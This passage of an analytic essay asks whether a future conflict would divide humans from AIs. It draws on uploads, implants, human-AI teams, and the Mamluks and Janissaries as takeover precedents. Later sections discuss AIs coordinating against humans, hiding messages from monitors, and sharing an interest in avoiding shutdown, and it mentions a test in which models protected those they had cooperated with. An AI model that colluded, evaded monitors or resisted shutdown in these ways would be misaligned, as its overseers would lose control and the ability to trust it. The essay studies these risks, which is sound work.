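Most existing models also keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they cannot learn or form new memories. An upload built this way could remember its old loyalties but not develop new ones.

The memo estimates that running one human brain at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of chip widely used for AI. At 20,000 chips each, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads. Unless uploads come to need far fewer chips, they could be influential as individuals but would hardly form a population.

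### What brain implants change

Brain implants are much further along. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, makes a device that records activity in the part of the brain that controls the hands and turns it into computer commands. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own announcements, reports that there were 21 participants worldwide by late January 2026 and that some had typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that the hospital operated on seven paralysed people in London between October and December 2025.

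AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reported in November that the FDA had allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that normally comes before an application for approval. By then, more than 30 people had received an implant. Doctors still cannot prescribe the implant outside a trial.

Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk hopes implants will eventually let humans and machines become one. Present implants only help people act on intentions they already have, so they give users no reason to side with AIs. They do make users dependent on a supplier. One medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day and would have good reason to oppose anyone who threatened to cut off its software. But people who need insulin depend on its manufacturers in the same way, and this has not made them a faction in any war.

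If some implants changed what their users wanted, other people might suspect every user of working for whoever controlled the software, including users whose implants only moved a cursor.

### Whose side uploads would take

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines that uploads, which he calls "ems", arrive before other human-level AI. In his summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, most ems are copies of a few hundred very productive humans. They typically run 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain and live in a few dense cities. Copying is so cheap that their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Many are "spurs", copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire. All humans have to retire, but they own much of the economy and quickly grow richer.

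Ems would have the same material interests as AIs. They would need chips and electricity, could gain from copying themselves, and would depend on people who could switch them off. But an em would also remember a childhood and might have human children. Hanson hopes that such ties, together with shared courts, banks and governments, would make ems reluctant to rob or kill humans.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued against this hope in a 2016 debate with Hanson on the economics website Econlib. Ems would experience about a thousand years in one human year, so a small risk in each em generation would soon add up. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, Caplan put the chance in one human year at about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after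 the em era, which might last a year or two.

Caplan chose the 0.5% figure for the sake of argument. At 0.05%, the yearly risk would be about 5%. He also assumed that each generation decides independently. If the same institutions restrain, or fail to restrain, every generation of ems, successive generations would tend to behave alike, and the risk would grow more slowly.

Family ties may protect humans less than Hanson hopes. If most ems are copies of a few hundred people, almost nobody alive would have a relative among them. The speed difference would also strain any remaining ties, since an em running 1,000 times as fast as a human would experience nearly 17 hours while the human thought for one minute. An employer could preserve these ties by making new copies from an early scan, so that each copy remembered leaving its family the day before. But the employer could just as easily copy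 an em that had forgotten its family.

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that human-like minds would be the dangerous ones. Robot-like AIs would leave humans in charge, while human-like ems (uploaded minds) would soon develop a separate identity and their own social networks, which could lead to genocide. They would see humans as a small, rich, idle minority living on their work. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, also expects an upload to be powerful and disconnected from humanity, but counts it as a mostly aligned AI. Caplan's argument suggests that this alignment may do little to protect humans, because human values include loyalty to one's own group.

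Ems might also quarrel among themselves. Hanson expects copies of one person to form clans, and he describes a class hierarchy based on speed. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, adds possible conflicts between em cities and between rich and poor clans. Retired ems would run slowly and, much like retired humans, live off their savings. Retired ems and retired humans would share an interest in upholding property law against fast, poor workers, both ems and AIs.

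If uploads sided with biological humans, the human side would include software that runs in data centers and copies itself, so AIs could not assume that every digital mind was a possible ally. Uploads might have more reason than other humans to fear AIs, because an upload that needed 20,000 chips would compete directly for compute with AIs that could do the same work on far fewer. Uploads might therefore want laws that reserved chips for them.

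If uploads sided with AIs instead, minds with human values would be fighting on both sides, so alien AI values could not fully explain the war. People would also have former friends and parents among their enemies. But this outcome would support the argument that AIs share a structural interest, because minds would have taken sides according to what they ran on and who could delete them, regardless of their values. Most humans would find this divide between biological and digital minds just as dangerous as one between humans and AIs.

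Humans could also change sides by uploading themselves. In the discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a commenter compared humans to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who had different individual interests and some of whom became industrialists instead of defending their class. Humans could likewise upload themselves and join the AIs. Another participant replied that digital minds would be very unequal, and that the less intelligent would be unable to restrain the more intelligent. Cost is another problem, because if only a few thousand people could afford to upload, the rest of humanity would have no escape, and some of its most powerful members would have less reason to defend it.

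### Which teams create loyalty

Humans and AIs that work together could become loyal to their team without any change to their bodies or brains. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers describing 54 experiments. It sorted the teams by how much members depended on one another, whether they could do each other's jobs, who led, and how they communicated. Five types appeared in at least three experiments each: AI Assistant, Ad-hoc Dependency, Ad-hoc Forced Dependency, Paired Equanimity and Group Equanimity. Eight experiments fitted no group.

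Most of these AIs acted more as advisers than as comrades. AIs advised in 32 experiments and managed in two, while humans advised in four and managed in 20. In 18 experiments, a human accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation before making the final decision. A radiologist who does this with an AI's diagnosis may come to rely on the AI without feeling that they are on the same side.

Two older experiments tested loyalty more directly. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people solve a problem with a computer. Participants told that their result depended on the computer's work as well as their own felt they were on a team with it and were more open to its suggestions. Merely giving the person and the computer a shared team identity had no such effect.

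In Marlena Fraune's *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020), 81 people competed in teams of humans and robots. Participants treated teammates better than opponents and humans better than robots. Team membership mattered more than being human, so they favoured their own robots over humans on the other team. A mixed coalition would need its human members to do the same, but the game was short and participants risked little for the robots.

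These results suggest that succeeding or failing together creates more loyalty than sharing a name. An AI Assistant is therefore the type most likely to remain a tool, because the human can ignore its advice and finish the job alone. People in the dependency types need the AI's help, but that may not make them loyal to it, since people also depend on tools such as parachutes, and an ad hoc team breaks up once its task is done. Loyalty seems most likely in the equanimity types, if humans and AIs share the work on similar terms for long enough to succeed and fail together.

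The experiments in the review could not show whether such a team would survive a conflict between humans and AIs. Most used one human and one AI, and the rest used several of one but only one of the other, so no team could have split into rival human-AI pairs. None of the experiments involved negotiation, because humans and AIs never deliberately held opposing views. A better test would put several humans and several AIs on two competing teams, then offer all the humans a reward for abandoning their AIs.

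A mixed coalition also needs loyalty from its AI members, not just its human ones. A soldier may risk his life to save a robot that would not do the same for him. The models in the shutdown test did more to protect those they had cooperated with, which hints that working together affects AIs' loyalties too. But nobody has yet shown that a model would protect a human teammate from other AIs when doing so conflicted with its instructions.

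### How societies have enforced unclear boundaries

Uploads and mixed teams would blur the line between humans and AIs, but blurred lines have often failed to prevent persecution. Governments have written rules for borderline cases. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 defined a white person as someone with no trace of non-white ancestry. It made an exception for people who were at most one-sixteenth American Indian, because some of the state's leading families claimed descent from Pocahontas.

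Nazi Germany had no biological test for who was Jewish, so officials relied on religious records. Under a decree of November 1935, anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents counted as a Jew. A person with two counted as a Jew if they belonged to a Jewish congregation or were married to a Jew, so their choice of spouse could determine their legal status. Otherwise they were usually classed as a *Mischling*, a person of mixed descent, with somewhat more rights.

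In other places the people in between became a third group. Apartheid South Africa classed many people of mixed descent as "Coloured" and gave them more rights than black Africans but fewer than whites. In 1984 the government offered Coloured and Indian South Africans their own chambers of parliament while still excluding the black majority. Even so, most eligible Coloured voters stayed away from the election, and many joined the movement against apartheid.

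Free people of colour in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, also ranked between whites and slaves. Many owned plantations and slaves of their own, but the law denied them equality with whites. After the slave revolt of 1791, some fought beside white planters and others beside the rebels. France granted free people of colour equal rights in 1792, which led many of them to side with its republican government.

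A government could enforce a line between humans and AIs in the same ways. It could classify any mind running on a chip, including an upload, as an AI, and courts might read existing bans on AI personhood that way. It could require uploads to accept an off switch before it recognised them as human, or make officials give up their implants. The cases from Virginia and Germany show that such a rule does not have to make biological sense, as long as officials can apply it.

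The objection is right that blurred boundaries do not keep the peace by themselves. But these governments could impose their rules because they were far stronger than most of the people they classified. Uploads that thought 1,000 times as fast as officials, or ran the officials' computers, might reject a classification they disliked. Saint-Domingue is a better guide here because its middle group was strong enough for its choice of allies to matter, and the offer of equal rights changed that choice.

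### Loyalty to existing people and AIs

Some humans may join a mixed coalition because they think they owe little to the human species. In a 2025 exchange, a critic told Barnett that his views on AI helped neither anyone now alive nor his own coalition. Barnett replied that he feels much more loyalty to everybody alive today than to the human species, which includes all the descendants that present people might have.

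Barnett also considered the theory that morality comes from agreements that benefit the coalition of people who make them. Potential descendants have nothing to offer people alive today. If future beings may nevertheless join the coalition, AIs have a stronger claim to membership, because they will probably be far more powerful than any biological descendants. On this view, someone alive today should prefer a coalition of existing people and future AIs to one of existing people and their descendants. Barnett does not hold this theory himself and regards his moral views mostly as personal preferences. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he also questions the assumption that a good future requires humans to keep control.

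An alliance with the powerful protects people only if the powerful want or need it. One participant in the discussion of aristocrats compared welcoming AIs' growing control to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. Another asked whether AIs would care about humans in return. Barnett's argument about power has the same weakness, because AIs would gain less from an agreement with humans as they became stronger. Many people care about their grandchildren, including those not yet born, so loyalty to everyone alive today includes some concern for future generations.

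Barnett argues that developing AI sooner could help people alive today by speeding up medical research, and he accepts that this benefit has to be weighed against the danger. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, having it a year earlier would save about 60 million lives. But an extra 0.75% chance of killing all 8 billion people would cause the same number of deaths on average. Someone who cared only about existing people should therefore oppose faster development if each year gained added more than 0.75 percentage points to that risk.

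A sick 80-year-old might accept a much higher risk from AI for a chance of a cure than a healthy 20-year-old who could safely wait. People who cared only about themselves and others alive today could therefore divide by age over how quickly to build AI, even if neither side opposed AIs as such.

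## Mamluks and Janissaries as precedents

For almost a thousand years, many rulers in the Muslim world built their armies around slaves whom they had raised to be loyal. Most of these soldiers were foreigners who stood out from the local population, and they often became stronger than their masters. In Egypt, slave soldiers called mamluks killed their sultan in 1250, and mamluks ruled the country until 1517. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' infantry corps, also overthrew several of their masters, but they always replaced them with members of the same family and usually had allies among craftsmen and clerics. Egypt therefore looks like a precedent for a divide between humans and AIs, while the Ottoman Empire looks like a precedent for coalitions that include both.

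### How rulers made loyal soldiers

The caliph al-Mutasim, who reigned from 833 to 842, put Turkish slaves at the centre of his army. In History Today's *Masters and Mamluks*, Adam Ali explains that al-Mutasim had seen troops abandon his brother in a civil war. Free warriors had loyalties to their tribes and home regions, but a foreign slave depended on his master for everything.

In Egypt, merchants sold boys from outside the Muslim world to the sultan or to an emir, a commander with his own troops. The boys had to be outsiders because Islamic law forbids enslaving free Muslims. At first most were Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, but by the late fourteenth century most were Circassians from the Caucasus. The historian Ibn Khaldun, whom Petry quotes in *The Mamluk Sultanate*, thought government buyers overpaid for boys to strengthen their loyalty.

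The boy was cut off from his family, converted to Islam, and spent years in his master's household or barracks learning to ride and fight. An older trainee, his *agha*, looked after him and a few other newcomers. After the training, the master freed him. This manumission created a lasting tie between the two men, which jurists compared to kinship because nobody could sell or give it away. The new soldier received pay or an *iqta*, the right to collect the revenue from a piece of land. He was also supposed to stand by the other men who had served the same master, a bond called *khushdashiyya*.

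The historian David Ayalon, whose work from the 1950s onwards shaped the modern picture of the Mamluks, emphasised their loyalty to their master, their solidarity with one another, and the principle that their rank could not be inherited. *Family, friend or foe?* (Sievert 2014) draws on later historians who found that mamluks often departed from this model. A boy who grew up in an emir's house might see the emir as a father, but a sultan with thousands of mamluks was more like an employer. One mamluk fought for his master, the emir Nawruz, against a rival, Shaykh, and entered Shaykh's service after Nawruz died.

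Amalia Levanoni, one of Ayalon's critics, studied the coalitions that backed candidates for the throne after 1382 and found none held together by *khushdashiyya* alone. Many mamluks also had real relatives nearby. From the fourteenth century, favoured emirs brought family members to Egypt, and these newcomers made reliable allies because they knew nobody else there. Training under one master gave two mamluks a reason to trust each other, as shared training might for two AI models in the same family, but other ties could outweigh it.

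### The killing of Turanshah

In 1240 al-Salih Ayyub, of Saladin's Ayyubid dynasty, became sultan of Egypt. He then bought Turkish mamluks in numbers that later chroniclers called unprecedented. According to History Today, he trusted them because they had stayed loyal when his other troops betrayed him. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, doubts this, because the chronicler al-Dhahabi wrote that most of al-Salih's mamluks had deserted him too. Lev finds it hard to explain why al-Salih still relied on them.

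Al-Salih died in November 1249 while a French crusade was advancing on Cairo. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been his slave, hid his death with the help of a eunuch who supervised his mamluks. They sent for al-Salih's son Turanshah, who was in exile far to the east. In February 1250 the Egyptians destroyed a French force that had broken into the town of al-Mansura. Turanshah arrived at about the same time and announced that he would replace the men his father had relied on. On 3 May 1250, his father's mamluks killed him.

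The men who killed Turanshah made Shajar al-Durr queen rather than declare a government of slave soldiers. Within three months she had to marry the mamluk commander Aybak, who took a royal title. A six-year-old Ayyubid prince became nominal ruler until Aybak felt safe enough to imprison him. The killers had accepted Turanshah as the heir, and his threat to dismiss them was reason enough to turn on him, whether or not they had any ambition for mamluks as a class.

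The chronicler Ibn Wasil later presented the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs and the saviours of Islam. He credited two of al-Salih's mamluk corps, including the Bahriyya, with the victory at al-Mansura. Lev once accepted this but now regards it as part of a story meant to justify mamluk rule, since he can find no confirmation. The Bahriyya was a small regiment, and its history over the next ten years makes it hard to believe that its members acted as a united group.

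### Ten years of changing sides

Within months of Turanshah's death, the Ayyubid prince al-Nasir Yusuf, who ruled Aleppo and Damascus, invaded Egypt. During the battle, mamluks who had belonged to his father deserted to Aybak. Ibn Wasil wrote that they did so because they were Turks, like the mamluks of Egypt. If he was right, being Turks mattered more to these mamluks than loyalty to their master's family. Lev asks why, if their sympathies were so obvious, al-Nasir Yusuf had not seen the danger.

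The alliances soon changed. In January 1254, Aybak used the same deserters to kill Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya, who had taken control of Alexandria and married into an Ayyubid family. Most of the regiment fled to al-Nasir Yusuf, the prince they had recently been fighting, and he let them keep land in Palestine. Three years later he suspected them of a plot, so they left for another Ayyubid, al-Mughith Umar of Karak. They attacked Egypt with him in 1257 and 1258 and lost both times. After the second defeat, Egypt's mamluk rulers executed the Bahriyya commanders they had captured.

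Baybars, who had become the regiment's leader, returned to Cairo in 1260. The sultan was now Qutuz, a former mamluk of Aybak who had taken part in Aqtay's murder. Qutuz welcomed Baybars and defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut on 3 September. Seven weeks later, Baybars and other conspirators murdered Qutuz, and Baybars became sultan.

For most of that decade, mamluks and members of the old ruling family fought together against other mamluks. They needed each other, since the Ayyubid princes had fortified cities, land and a recognised right to rule, while the exiled mamluks had military skill and nowhere to live. But in 1263 Baybars lured his old ally al-Mughith Umar out of Karak and had him killed. The Ayyubids of Hama, who had submitted to the new rulers, kept their city as vassals for most of the period until 1341.

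### Who could rule and who won

In 1253, Arab tribes in Egypt rebelled under a leader who said that free Arabs had a better right to rule than slaves did. Aybak sent Aqtay, already his most dangerous rival, to crush them. Aqtay won, and Aybak had him killed soon afterwards. The mamluks could unite to keep power from the local population while preparing to fight each other for it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale over the next two and a half centuries. When a sultan died, each leading emir mobilised his own household and clients, then tried to win over the dead sultan's mamluks. Sievert finds that in the fifteenth century these factions had no lasting symbols or programmes and broke up after the struggle, and that their members often changed sides. The winner commonly dropped supporters he no longer needed so that the rest could have larger shares, as Fearon's theory of coalitions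 would predict. In 1421 the regent Tatar married his predecessor's widow to gain her household's support, and divorced her once he could do without it.

Ordinary Egyptians were mostly bystanders in these struggles. They worked as judges, scholars and officials, and mamluk families married into theirs, but they could not compete for the throne. Lev cites the historian Koby Yosef's argument that before 1382, Turkish origin and language set the ruling elite apart more than slavery did. An Egyptian could learn Turkish, which helped at least one official's career, but he could not change where he came from.

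Mamluks also limited what their own sons could inherit. A son was born free and Muslim, so he could not normally become a mamluk, and his father's *iqta* returned to the state. But some sons became emirs anyway, and fathers could leave them an income by placing property in a religious endowment. Descendants of the sultan Qalawun held the throne for most of the period from 1279 to 1382, though powerful emirs controlled many of them.

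After 1412, almost every sultan's son who succeeded his father quickly lost the throne. Sievert thinks the emirs enthroned these sons to gain time while they organised their factions. In 1453 the sultan Jaqmaq tried to prevent such an overthrow by abdicating in favour of his adult son Uthman. But the treasury was empty when Uthman had to pay his soldiers their accession bonus, and an elderly emir replaced him. Arnold von Harff, a German pilgrim who visited Egypt in the late 1490s, described an emir who besieged the citadel with about 3,000 mamluks to drive out a sultan's son. The emir objected that no one born a "heathen", Harff's word for a Muslim, should be sultan.

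Men had to be mamluks to compete for power, and rivalries between mamluk households determined which of them won it. A division can therefore dominate a society even if members of the stronger group spend most of their time fighting one another. Even if rival AIs fought constantly, each side would not necessarily have human partners. The AIs might fight like the emirs of 1421, who were rivals but agreed that no Egyptian could be sultan. Coalitions of humans and AIs would last only if the humans kept something the AIs needed, as the Ayyubid princes did with the mamluks for about ten years.

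Rulers who relied on imported soldiers may have weakened their subjects' bargaining power long before any soldier rebelled. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compare Muslim rulers with European kings. Kings depended on local lords for troops, so the lords could demand something in return. Sultans who could buy an army abroad had less need to bargain. Blaydes and Chaney argue that this may help explain why England, and not Egypt, had the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which secured Parliament's power over the king. They also find that sultans gained no security from the arrangement, since their reigns became less stable over time while those of European kings grew longer. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that slave armies were the cause. But a government that replaced its soldiers with AIs would likewise have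 less need of its citizens' consent, even if the AIs stayed obedient.

### The Janissaries and their allies

The Ottomans took their early Janissaries mainly from their own Christian subjects. Every few years, officials visited villages, mostly in the Balkans, and took some of the boys, commonly one from every forty households. Most of the boys converted to Islam, worked for Turkish farmers for several years to learn the language, and then trained as soldiers. The most promising went to the palace, and according to History Today, most Ottoman viziers came from this group. These boys still had family inside the empire. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, who came from a Serbian family and later became grand vizier, helped restore the Serbian Orthodox patriarchate in 1557, and a relative became patriarch.

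At first, Janissaries in active service were not supposed to marry or practise a trade. By the late sixteenth century many did both, partly because their pay bought less and less. They brought their sons into the corps, and butchers, boatmen and shopkeepers joined for its tax exemptions and legal protection. The levy of Christian boys dwindled during the seventeenth century. By the early nineteenth century the rolls listed more than 100,000 men, many of whom would never have gone on campaign.

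Caselli and Coleman's model helps explain the change. It had once been almost impossible for a Muslim townsman to become a Janissary, but now he could do it through family, friends or money. As the corps grew, its privileges had to be divided among more men. Its members also acquired relatives, customers and business partners throughout Istanbul, so a threat to the Janissaries' pay or privileges threatened many other people.

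The young sultan Osman II blamed the Janissaries for a disappointing campaign in Poland in 1621. The next year he prepared to leave for Mecca, and a rumour spread that he really meant to raise a new army in Anatolia and Syria. Janissaries and cavalrymen rebelled. Leading religious scholars, many with their own grievances against Osman, took the soldiers' demands to the palace, though some accepted a change of sultan only under pressure. The rebels put Osman's uncle Mustafa on the throne, and Osman was soon murdered.

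Selim III created a rival army, trained it in European drill, and imposed new taxes to pay for it. In May 1807 the auxiliary troops who guarded the Bosphorus forts mutinied, and the Janissaries joined them. Many townspeople and guild members sympathised with the rebels because they resented the taxes and had ties to the Janissary corps. The empire's chief religious authority approved Selim's removal, and his cousin became sultan. The main division was between a reforming court with its new troops and the Janissaries with their civilian and clerical allies.

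Mahmud II, who came to the throne in 1808, prepared more carefully. He was soon the only living man in the dynasty, which made him hard to replace. He spent years winning over religious scholars and putting loyal officers in important posts, and in 1826 he announced a new corps with modern drill. When the Janissaries rebelled in June, scholars, students and many townspeople gathered against them under a banner believed to have belonged to the Prophet. The sultan's gunners shelled the Janissaries' barracks, thousands of men died, and Mahmud abolished the corps. Alliances had made the Janissaries strong, but in 1826 they lost allies they had relied on.

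Historians disagree about whom these alliances served. Ottoman reformers described the Janissaries as a corrupt obstacle to progress, while Baki Tezcan argues in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010) that they and the religious scholars had become a real check on the sultan's power. On either view, slave soldiers had allied with people who had never been slaves. But easier entry may not be the only reason the Janissaries never took the throne for themselves. They may also have had more respect for their dynasty than the Mamluks had for theirs. By 1622 the Ottoman family had ruled for more than three centuries, whereas in 1250 the Ayyubid princes were feuding with one another, less than a century after Saladin took power.

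### The comparison with an AI takeover

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a playful essay by Reed and Humzah Khan (2025), is the best-known use of the Mamluks in this debate. It describes their seizure of power in 1250 as an early failure of alignment. Reed and Khan note that the state created the Mamluks for a purpose, trained them to be loyal and gave them more and more power, and that they then took over during a succession crisis. The rules that should have contained them, which excluded their sons and returned their land to the state, did not prevent this. Reed and Khan conclude that, to take over, the Mamluks needed only to be better at their jobs than anyone else and to stay coordinated in a crisis.

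Their second parallel is that the mamluks, they argue, later took control of their own training, since only mamluks could recruit and train new ones. They compare this with autonomous replication and adaptation, the feared ability of an AI to copy and improve itself without human help. They also count 47 sultans in 267 years, an average of 5.7 years each, which reflects the divisions among the mamluks. New sultans commonly replaced their predecessors' senior men with their own.

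Reed and Khan oversimplify some of this history. They write of "perfect initial obedience", but most of al-Salih's mamluks reportedly deserted him in 1240. They also credit the Bahriyya with defeating the crusaders, which Lev now doubts. They joke that nobody thought of export controls on slaves, but popes banned Christians from trading with Egypt after the crusaders lost Acre in 1291. Around 1317, the friar William Adam complained that Genoese merchants were still shipping boys to Egypt. The Mamluks depended on foreign suppliers, as AIs depend on chip factories, but the people who wanted to cut off the supply could not make the merchants obey.

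The essay ends by suggesting, hopefully, that the failure to keep the mamluks loyal might have been good for civilisation, since Cairo became one of the largest and richest cities of its time. One reader objected that mamluks needed a flourishing society, while advanced AIs might have no use for humans and would then have to care about them deliberately. The reader proposed training AIs by having them help weaker systems, in the hope that they would learn to care about the weak. Nobody has shown that this habit would carry over to humans, and the mamluks' training is a reason for doubt, because it made them loyal to their master but not to his son.

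Another reader cited Peter Turchin's claim that the Mamluk regime was stable because it could regulate the size of its elite by buying more or fewer slaves. The reader expected an AI regime to have the same advantage. But many emirs also bought mamluks, so no sultan fully controlled the total, and the regime was far more secure than the sultans who led it. A third reader asked whether there would be one AI trainer or many, and pointed out that if several AIs fought, the harm to humans might not depend much on which one won.

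### Where the comparison breaks down

The mamluks' dependence on farmers is the most important difference. Their incomes came largely from land that Egyptian peasants worked, so a mamluk who drove the peasants away would have ruined himself. In terms of Mohseni's model, mamluks would have produced almost nothing without other people, so they had to leave those people enough to live on. Humans would lose this protection once AIs could run farms, mines and factories themselves. The prosperity of medieval Cairo is therefore poor evidence about how people would live under AI rulers.

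Mamluks were also human, and a freed mamluk shared his subjects' religion, could marry a local woman, and might hope that paying for a mosque would help his soul. These ties gave mamluks reasons to want Egypt to do well, though they didn't give Egyptians a share of power. An AI might have learned the same values from its training data, or it might only have learned to talk about them.

The need for recruits also helped to create factions among the mamluks. A mamluk could not copy himself, and his son was not supposed to succeed him, so each sultan bought boys who owed their careers to him and had no particular loyalty to the older men. An AI that controlled its own training could fill every position with copies of itself. That would remove one of the main causes of conflict among mamluks, so a ruling group of AIs might be more united than the mamluks were. But if several lineages of AIs shared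 power, each could gain by making extra copies of itself, a temptation that emirs did not have in quite the same form.

Three conclusions do not depend on the soldiers being human. First, a powerful group can shut everyone else out even while its members fight one another. Second, soldiers loyal to one person may not be loyal to that person's successor. This matters for any plan to train AIs to obey a particular president or chief executive, because the most dangerous time may be when that person dies or leaves office. Third, a division weakens when outsiders can join the privileged group, as shopkeepers joined the Janissaries. This is unlikely to happen by itself with AIs, because humans can't become AIs. Humans and AIs could share property and businesses, but laws against AI personhood would make this harder.

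### Whether these cases are typical

Slave soldiers took the throne of Egypt in 1250, which makes it a natural precedent for AI takeover. A fair test would also include slave soldiers who did not take power. History Today mentions the helots who accompanied Spartan armies and the slaves whom Rome enlisted against Hannibal, none of whom came to rule. These were mostly emergency recruits with little status, so professional slave armies are a better comparison for AIs that run much of a country. Several of the most famous risings by such armies ended differently from the one in Egypt.

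| Soldiers | What they did | Who ruled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish guards of the Abbasid caliph, 861 | Killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil | Another Abbasid |
| Ibn Tulun, a member of the Abbasids' Turkish guard, 868 | Made himself independent as governor of Egypt | His family in Egypt until 905, the Abbasids in Iraq |
| Alp Tegin, a slave general of the Samanid dynasty, 962 | Defeated his master's troops and conquered Ghazna | He and his successors in Ghazna, the Samanids at home |
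| Mamluks and eunuch commanders in Egypt, 1240 | Deposed an Ayyubid sultan | His brother, al-Salih Ayyub |
| Al-Salih's mamluks, 1250 | Killed Turanshah | Mamluks, at first in the name of an Ayyubid child |
| Janissaries, 1622 | Overthrew Osman II | Osman's uncle |
| Janissaries, 1807 | Helped to depose Selim III | Selim's cousin |
| Janissaries, 1826 | Rebelled against Mahmud II | Mahmud II |

Slave soldiers took over the state they served in only one of the eight cases. Two more ended with a slave commander ruling a separate territory. In four, the soldiers replaced a ruler with one of his relatives, and in the last they lost. The table includes only dramatic events, so it is not a random sample. Other Ayyubid princes, including al-Salih's father and uncles, kept mamluk regiments for years without losing their thrones to them. Slave soldiers could therefore take over a state but usually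 did not, although rulers who relied on them often had to accept their interference in the succession.

A threat to replace the soldiers preceded the risings of 1250, 1622, 1807 and 1826. Their shared interest in not being replaced resembles the interest AIs may share in avoiding shutdown and retraining. But rulers often replaced slave soldiers successfully. History Today notes that new rulers who established themselves often purged their predecessors' slaves. Al-Salih did something similar after taking power in 1240. He stayed in Cairo's citadel, arrested the commanders he distrusted and gave their land to his own mamluks. By 1241 he had replaced most of the old emirs.

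Al-Salih and Mahmud II both had other troops to rely on when they moved against their old ones, but Turanshah announced his plans while surrounded by the men he meant to dismiss. A company that wanted to shut down a powerful AI would be in Turanshah's position if that AI ran its computers and guarded its data centers. The company would be safer with a second system that could do the same work and had no reason to side with the first. This would be easier to arrange if AIs were divided.

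## Whether humans lose even if AIs are divided

A company that has one AI watch another is betting that the two will not make a deal, and some people would make the same bet with powerful AIs in general. If AIs with different goals have no loyalty to each other, humans could reward each of them for exposing the others' plots, and so keep some control over systems much cleverer than themselves. Thane Ruthenis replies to this plan in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. He accepts that the AIs would be rivals, but thinks humans would lose anyway.

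### Who gets to the negotiating table

The argument starts with a few powerful parties that distrust one another, and weaker parties that own something the powerful ones want. The powerful can exchange offers with each other quickly and precisely, but deal with the weak slowly and vaguely. An agreement about who gets what usually goes through many drafts. People present for a draft can object to terms that would hurt them, but terms that hurt only absent people tend to survive because nobody objects. After enough drafts, the agreement benefits the powerful at the expense of the weak, even if the powerful never felt loyal to each other. Ruthenis thinks this is how oligarchs who fear and hate each other still manage to exploit a country together.

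Suppose humans own 20 units of land and chips. Two equally strong AIs could seize them together, but either AI could stop the other from doing it alone. Humans offer the first AI 12 units to defend the remaining 8. It would get only 10 by splitting everything evenly with its rival, so it should accept. But the rival can offer it 13 and keep 7, humans can then offer 14, and so on. Whichever two parties agree, the third can promise one of them more. The outcome depends on who can make a deal binding before the next offer arrives. If the AIs can exchange a thousand offers between two meetings with humans, they will probably reach a binding deal with each other first.

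The tribe in Ruthenis's story, which offers to help one colonising nation trap the other, has the same problem. The nation that receives the offer takes it seriously, but also hints at it to its rival to win a concession in other talks, perhaps over a trade treaty. Each hint makes the rival more suspicious and the trap less likely to work, so the offer has lost much of its value by the next meeting with the tribe. The tribe could not improve the offer before then because it did not know that anything had changed.

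AIs might be able to coordinate without communicating. Ruthenis expects very capable AIs to reason more and more alike, because each will look for the most reliable way to reach its goals. Each AI could then predict what the others would decide by examining its own reasoning. Humans would be left out, like a suspect whose alibi doesn't match those of two others who know each other well enough to invent the same details in separate rooms. Barnett replies that the hard part of cooperation is synchronising messages and work, and that a better theory of rational choice doesn't make this easier. Predicting each other also doesn't determine how AIs would divide the gains, since two that understand each other perfectly may both want 60%.

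If two AIs could prove to each other what they valued, they could also merge into a successor that served both their goals. Humans could not safely join such a merger without a way to check the successor's values. One of the AIs could teach them how, but that would only add another party it had to share with. Ruthenis admits that each AI might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour while they were building it.

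Humans could forbid AIs to conspire, but AIs that exchange ordinary text or code could hide messages in slightly odd phrasing. An AI used to find these messages would have to read them, and even the first might give it a good argument for changing sides. Ruthenis considers all these methods plausible but thinks AIs could work together against humans without them, since human rivals have often exploited weaker people just by talking to each other more.

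The argument assumes that humans have no capable AI they can trust. A loyal AI adviser as quick as the other AIs could attend every meeting on its owner's behalf, and one such adviser might be enough to warn everyone else. Ruthenis describes a world in which nobody knows how to build or recognise a loyal AI.

### How much a small share of power is worth

In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf showed that a member of a voting body can have many votes and no power. On the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York, three members had 31, 31 and 28 of the 115 votes. Any two of them formed a majority, so a fourth member with 21 votes could never change a result. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. Banzhaf measured power by counting how often each member is critical, and the Banzhaf index is each member's share of the total.

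Suppose two AI blocs each hold 45% of all power, two human groups each hold 5%, and a coalition needs 51% to win. Six coalitions can win. A member is critical if its coalition would lose without it. Each AI bloc is critical in four of the winning coalitions, and each human group is critical in two. For example, one AI bloc and both human groups have 55%, and would lose if either human group left. Humans therefore hold 4 of the 12 critical positions, or a third of the Banzhaf power, with only a tenth of the actual power. They would still hold a third if the AI blocs had 49% each and the human groups 1% each.

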